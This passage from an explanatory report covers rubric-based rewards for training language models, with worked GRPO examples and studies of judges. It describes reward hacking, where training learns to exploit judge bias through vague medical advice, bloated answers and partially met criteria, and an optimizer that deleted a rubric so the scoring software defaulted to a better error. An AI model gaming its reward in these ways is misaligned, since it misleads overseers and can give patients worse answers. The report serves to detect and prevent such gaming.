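A synthetic set also contains only failures that someone thought of. Rohlfs and colleagues say it may underrepresent disputed or culturally specific failures. Some of the models that wrote the cases also serve as judges, so the judges may recognize these cases more easily than real failures. A random audit of unflagged conversations, graded by teachers, would help fill these gaps.

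The design suits MagicSchool's purpose because analysts need only a few good examples of a problem to fix the product. Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimous rule would be wrong for live moderation. In a system that releases medical answers, the company would want the opposite rule, escalating after a single failed run.

### From criterion scores to a reward

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's answers a score, called a reward, and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. For mathematics or code, a program can calculate the reward by checking the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no such check exists.

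*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted rubric score much like Autorubric's as the reward. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the judge marks as met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a pitfall, such as an unsafe dose, has a weight of 0.9.

Suppose a medical rubric has one criterion of each kind, and the assistant writes four answers to the same question:

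| Answer | Names urgent symptoms (1.0) | Asks about medication (0.7) | Suggests a follow-up (0.3) | Avoids unsafe dose (0.9) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.76 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.66 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.41 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.71, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This gives +0.25 for A, −0.25 for B, +1.39 for C and −1.39 for D. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that answers like A and C become more likely and answers like B and D less likely. Gunjal and colleagues did this for about 20,000 medical questions, sampling 16 answers to each.

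Now suppose B says only "see a doctor if it gets worse", and the judge mistakenly accepts this as naming the urgent symptoms. B's reward rises to 1.00 and its adjusted score to +0.86. A's adjusted score falls to −0.14 because the group average has risen. Training now encourages B and discourages A, even though only A named the urgent symptoms.

The judge can also read the whole rubric and return one overall score, which avoids choosing numerical weights. This method worked best overall for Gunjal and colleagues. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the model trained this way scored 34.8% with physician-written rubrics and 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers, compared with 23.9% when trained with a simple 1-to-10 rating. With model-written rubrics made without reference answers, it scored only 32.0%.

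GPT-4o mini supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers, so the gains may partly reflect features that this model scores highly. Researchers need expert ratings to determine whether rubric rewards produce answers that experts prefer.

### Gains that experts confirmed

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans. A model had first extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for judging a plan to reach each goal. A frozen copy of the Qwen model from before this training judged the plans. It had access to the criteria, while the model in training did not, which made grading a plan easier than writing one.

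Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the automatically written criteria. Goel and colleagues consulted no experts during development, so their preferences could not have influenced the training.

The expert study covered only machine learning. For medicine and other sciences, Goel and colleagues relied on a panel of models and found relative improvements of 12 to 22%. They also had to limit plan length, because rubric rewards favor longer plans and early training made the plans much longer.

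### Why training finds the judge's errors

Agreement between a judge and experts is an average over the answers used to measure it. Training changes the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum of true quality, bias and random noise:

$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

Bias raises the reward for the same kind of answer every time, so the model can learn to produce more of that kind. Researchers call this reward hacking, though the model need not intend to cheat. Noise gives training no consistent direction because it raises the reward for different answers each time.

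The company's judge shows how far agreement can fall. Suppose all 18 of its wrong passes went to answers with the same vague advice to "see a doctor if anything changes". These are 9% of the 200 answers. If training raises their share to 40% and leaves the rest of the mix as it was, the figures change as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 72% | 82% |
| Experts pass | 70% | 46% |
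| Judge and experts agree | 84% | 55% |

The judge would still give every old answer the same verdict, and anyone watching only the reward would think that the assistant had improved.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

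| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: agreement with panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Medicine: new credits that the panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science: agreement with panel before training | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Science: new credits that the panel rejected | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Even at the first measurement, the judges were wrong about new credits, the ones that training had just begun to reward, far more often than their overall agreement would suggest. Overall agreement also includes many criteria that are easy to judge.

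On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. These comparisons all rely on a panel of models, whose members agreed with human graders at a macro-F1 of about 0.79 to 0.81. No experts graded the answers during training.

About a third of the wrong credits occurred when a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. Rubric writers can reduce this problem by splitting such criteria, for example by making "explains the risk" and "names an alternative" separate. In most of the other cases, the judge credited something the answer only implied or accepted a related but different point.

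Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would not fix gaps in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with the stronger judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained model, while models grading without it preferred the original. Completeness had improved, but factual correctness, conciseness and relevance had declined. If a rubric awards points for mentioning ten things and deducts none for false statements, training can produce longer answers with more false statements.

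Optimization can also exploit flaws in the scoring software. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to match reference scores more closely. The program deleted the rubric, which made the judge's output unreadable to the software. The software then gave everything a default score of 3, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

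In September 2026, Meta announced a method that corrects the judge using experts' writing instead of their ratings. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge.

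The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section, the AI version scored higher every time. These rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that summarized the whole paper scored well. The human versions lost points for leaving out details that belonged in other sections. Training on such scores would teach a model to write more bloated sections.

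To correct this, Meta's researchers revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the human sections scored higher than the model's. On papers held out from the revision, the model's sections went from scoring 4.2 points higher on average to 2.76 points lower. The researchers then trained a Qwen model with the new rubrics, looked for remaining differences from human writing, and repeated the process.

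This assumes that the published text is better. A rubric could widen the gap by rewarding superficial habits of human authors, although the optimizer was instructed to look for real differences in quality. The learned rubrics scored high-quality human papers 1.39 points above GPT-5.6's writing but low-quality ones only 0.37 points above it, which suggests that the optimizer partly succeeded.

The training results also show that a model can easily overfit to one rubric. On a scale where the human section scores 10, the first round of training raised the model's score on the first rubric from 8.1 to 11.0 but lowered its score on the second from 10.4 to 7.0. A second round, with both rubrics, brought the second score back to 10.4. On a third rubric, not used in training, the final model scored 9.6, up from 8.4.

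In story writing, the trained model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with a human average of 17, but its rubric score still rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Adding a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 20 without reducing the rubric score. This is a good reason to measure properties such as length directly where possible.

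The human evidence consists of 38 blind comparisons. The researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers, and in 19 of 20 on stories. The exact 95% intervals run from 65% to 99% for papers and from 75% to almost 100% for stories, so the training very probably produced writing that these readers preferred. But these readers developed the method, and although they were experts on the papers, they may not have been experts on fiction. The comparisons also do not show whether the trained model writes as well as the human authors.

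The evidence does not support the claim by Jason Weston, one of Meta's researchers, that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", quoted in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). On Wikipedia articles, training raised the model's score from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. The researchers call the human study small and preliminary, and acknowledge that their rubrics may favor their own model.

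### Expert labels during and after training

A stronger judge is the simplest remedy, and it helped a great deal in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. A second judge can also help detect when the model is exploiting the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. If one judge always scores higher by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. But if the judges share a bias, their scores can rise together, and neither set of scores reveals a problem that the rubric omits.

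Researchers can also try to write rubrics that are harder to exploit. Training with rubrics from *RubricArmor* (2026) raised a small Qwen model's length-adjusted win rate on an automatic benchmark by 56% relative to the untrained model. The improvement over the best competing method was 6.6%. A model judges that benchmark, so experts might not see the same gain.

Fresh expert labels are the more direct check. At regular intervals during training, experts can grade a random sample of the model's current answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. A small sample is enough to detect large-scale exploitation. In the company's example, experts grading 30 answers that the judge passed would find about four bad ones before training and about 15 after. Detecting a smaller change, such as a rise from 12.5% to 16% in the share of passed answers that are bad, would take more than 1,500 grades at each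 of the two points being compared.

Experts can use limited time better by focusing on criteria that the judge has newly marked as met, since errors are most common there. Such a sample can show that exploitation has begun and what form it takes, so the company can rewrite a criterion or correct the judge before training continues. The sample can't be used to estimate the pass rate without adjustment. The company also needs separate labels for the final evaluation, as it does when tuning a judge.

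The company should run that final evaluation on questions that were not used in training, with experts who did not write the rubric. The experts should give and explain an overall preference before they see any criteria. *Into the Unknown* (2026) shows how to use such explanations. Researchers criticized AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, and the evaluators calculated what share of the criticisms the rubric addressed. The average was between 89% and 100% on the three questions they asked. The next version of a rubric should add criteria for the criticisms that the current one misses.

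If experts truly prefer the trained assistant in 70% of comparisons, about 47 comparisons give an 80% chance of ruling out a tie. If they prefer it in only 55%, the company needs nearly 800. The company should set the number in advance and run the evaluation once, on the version it intends to release.
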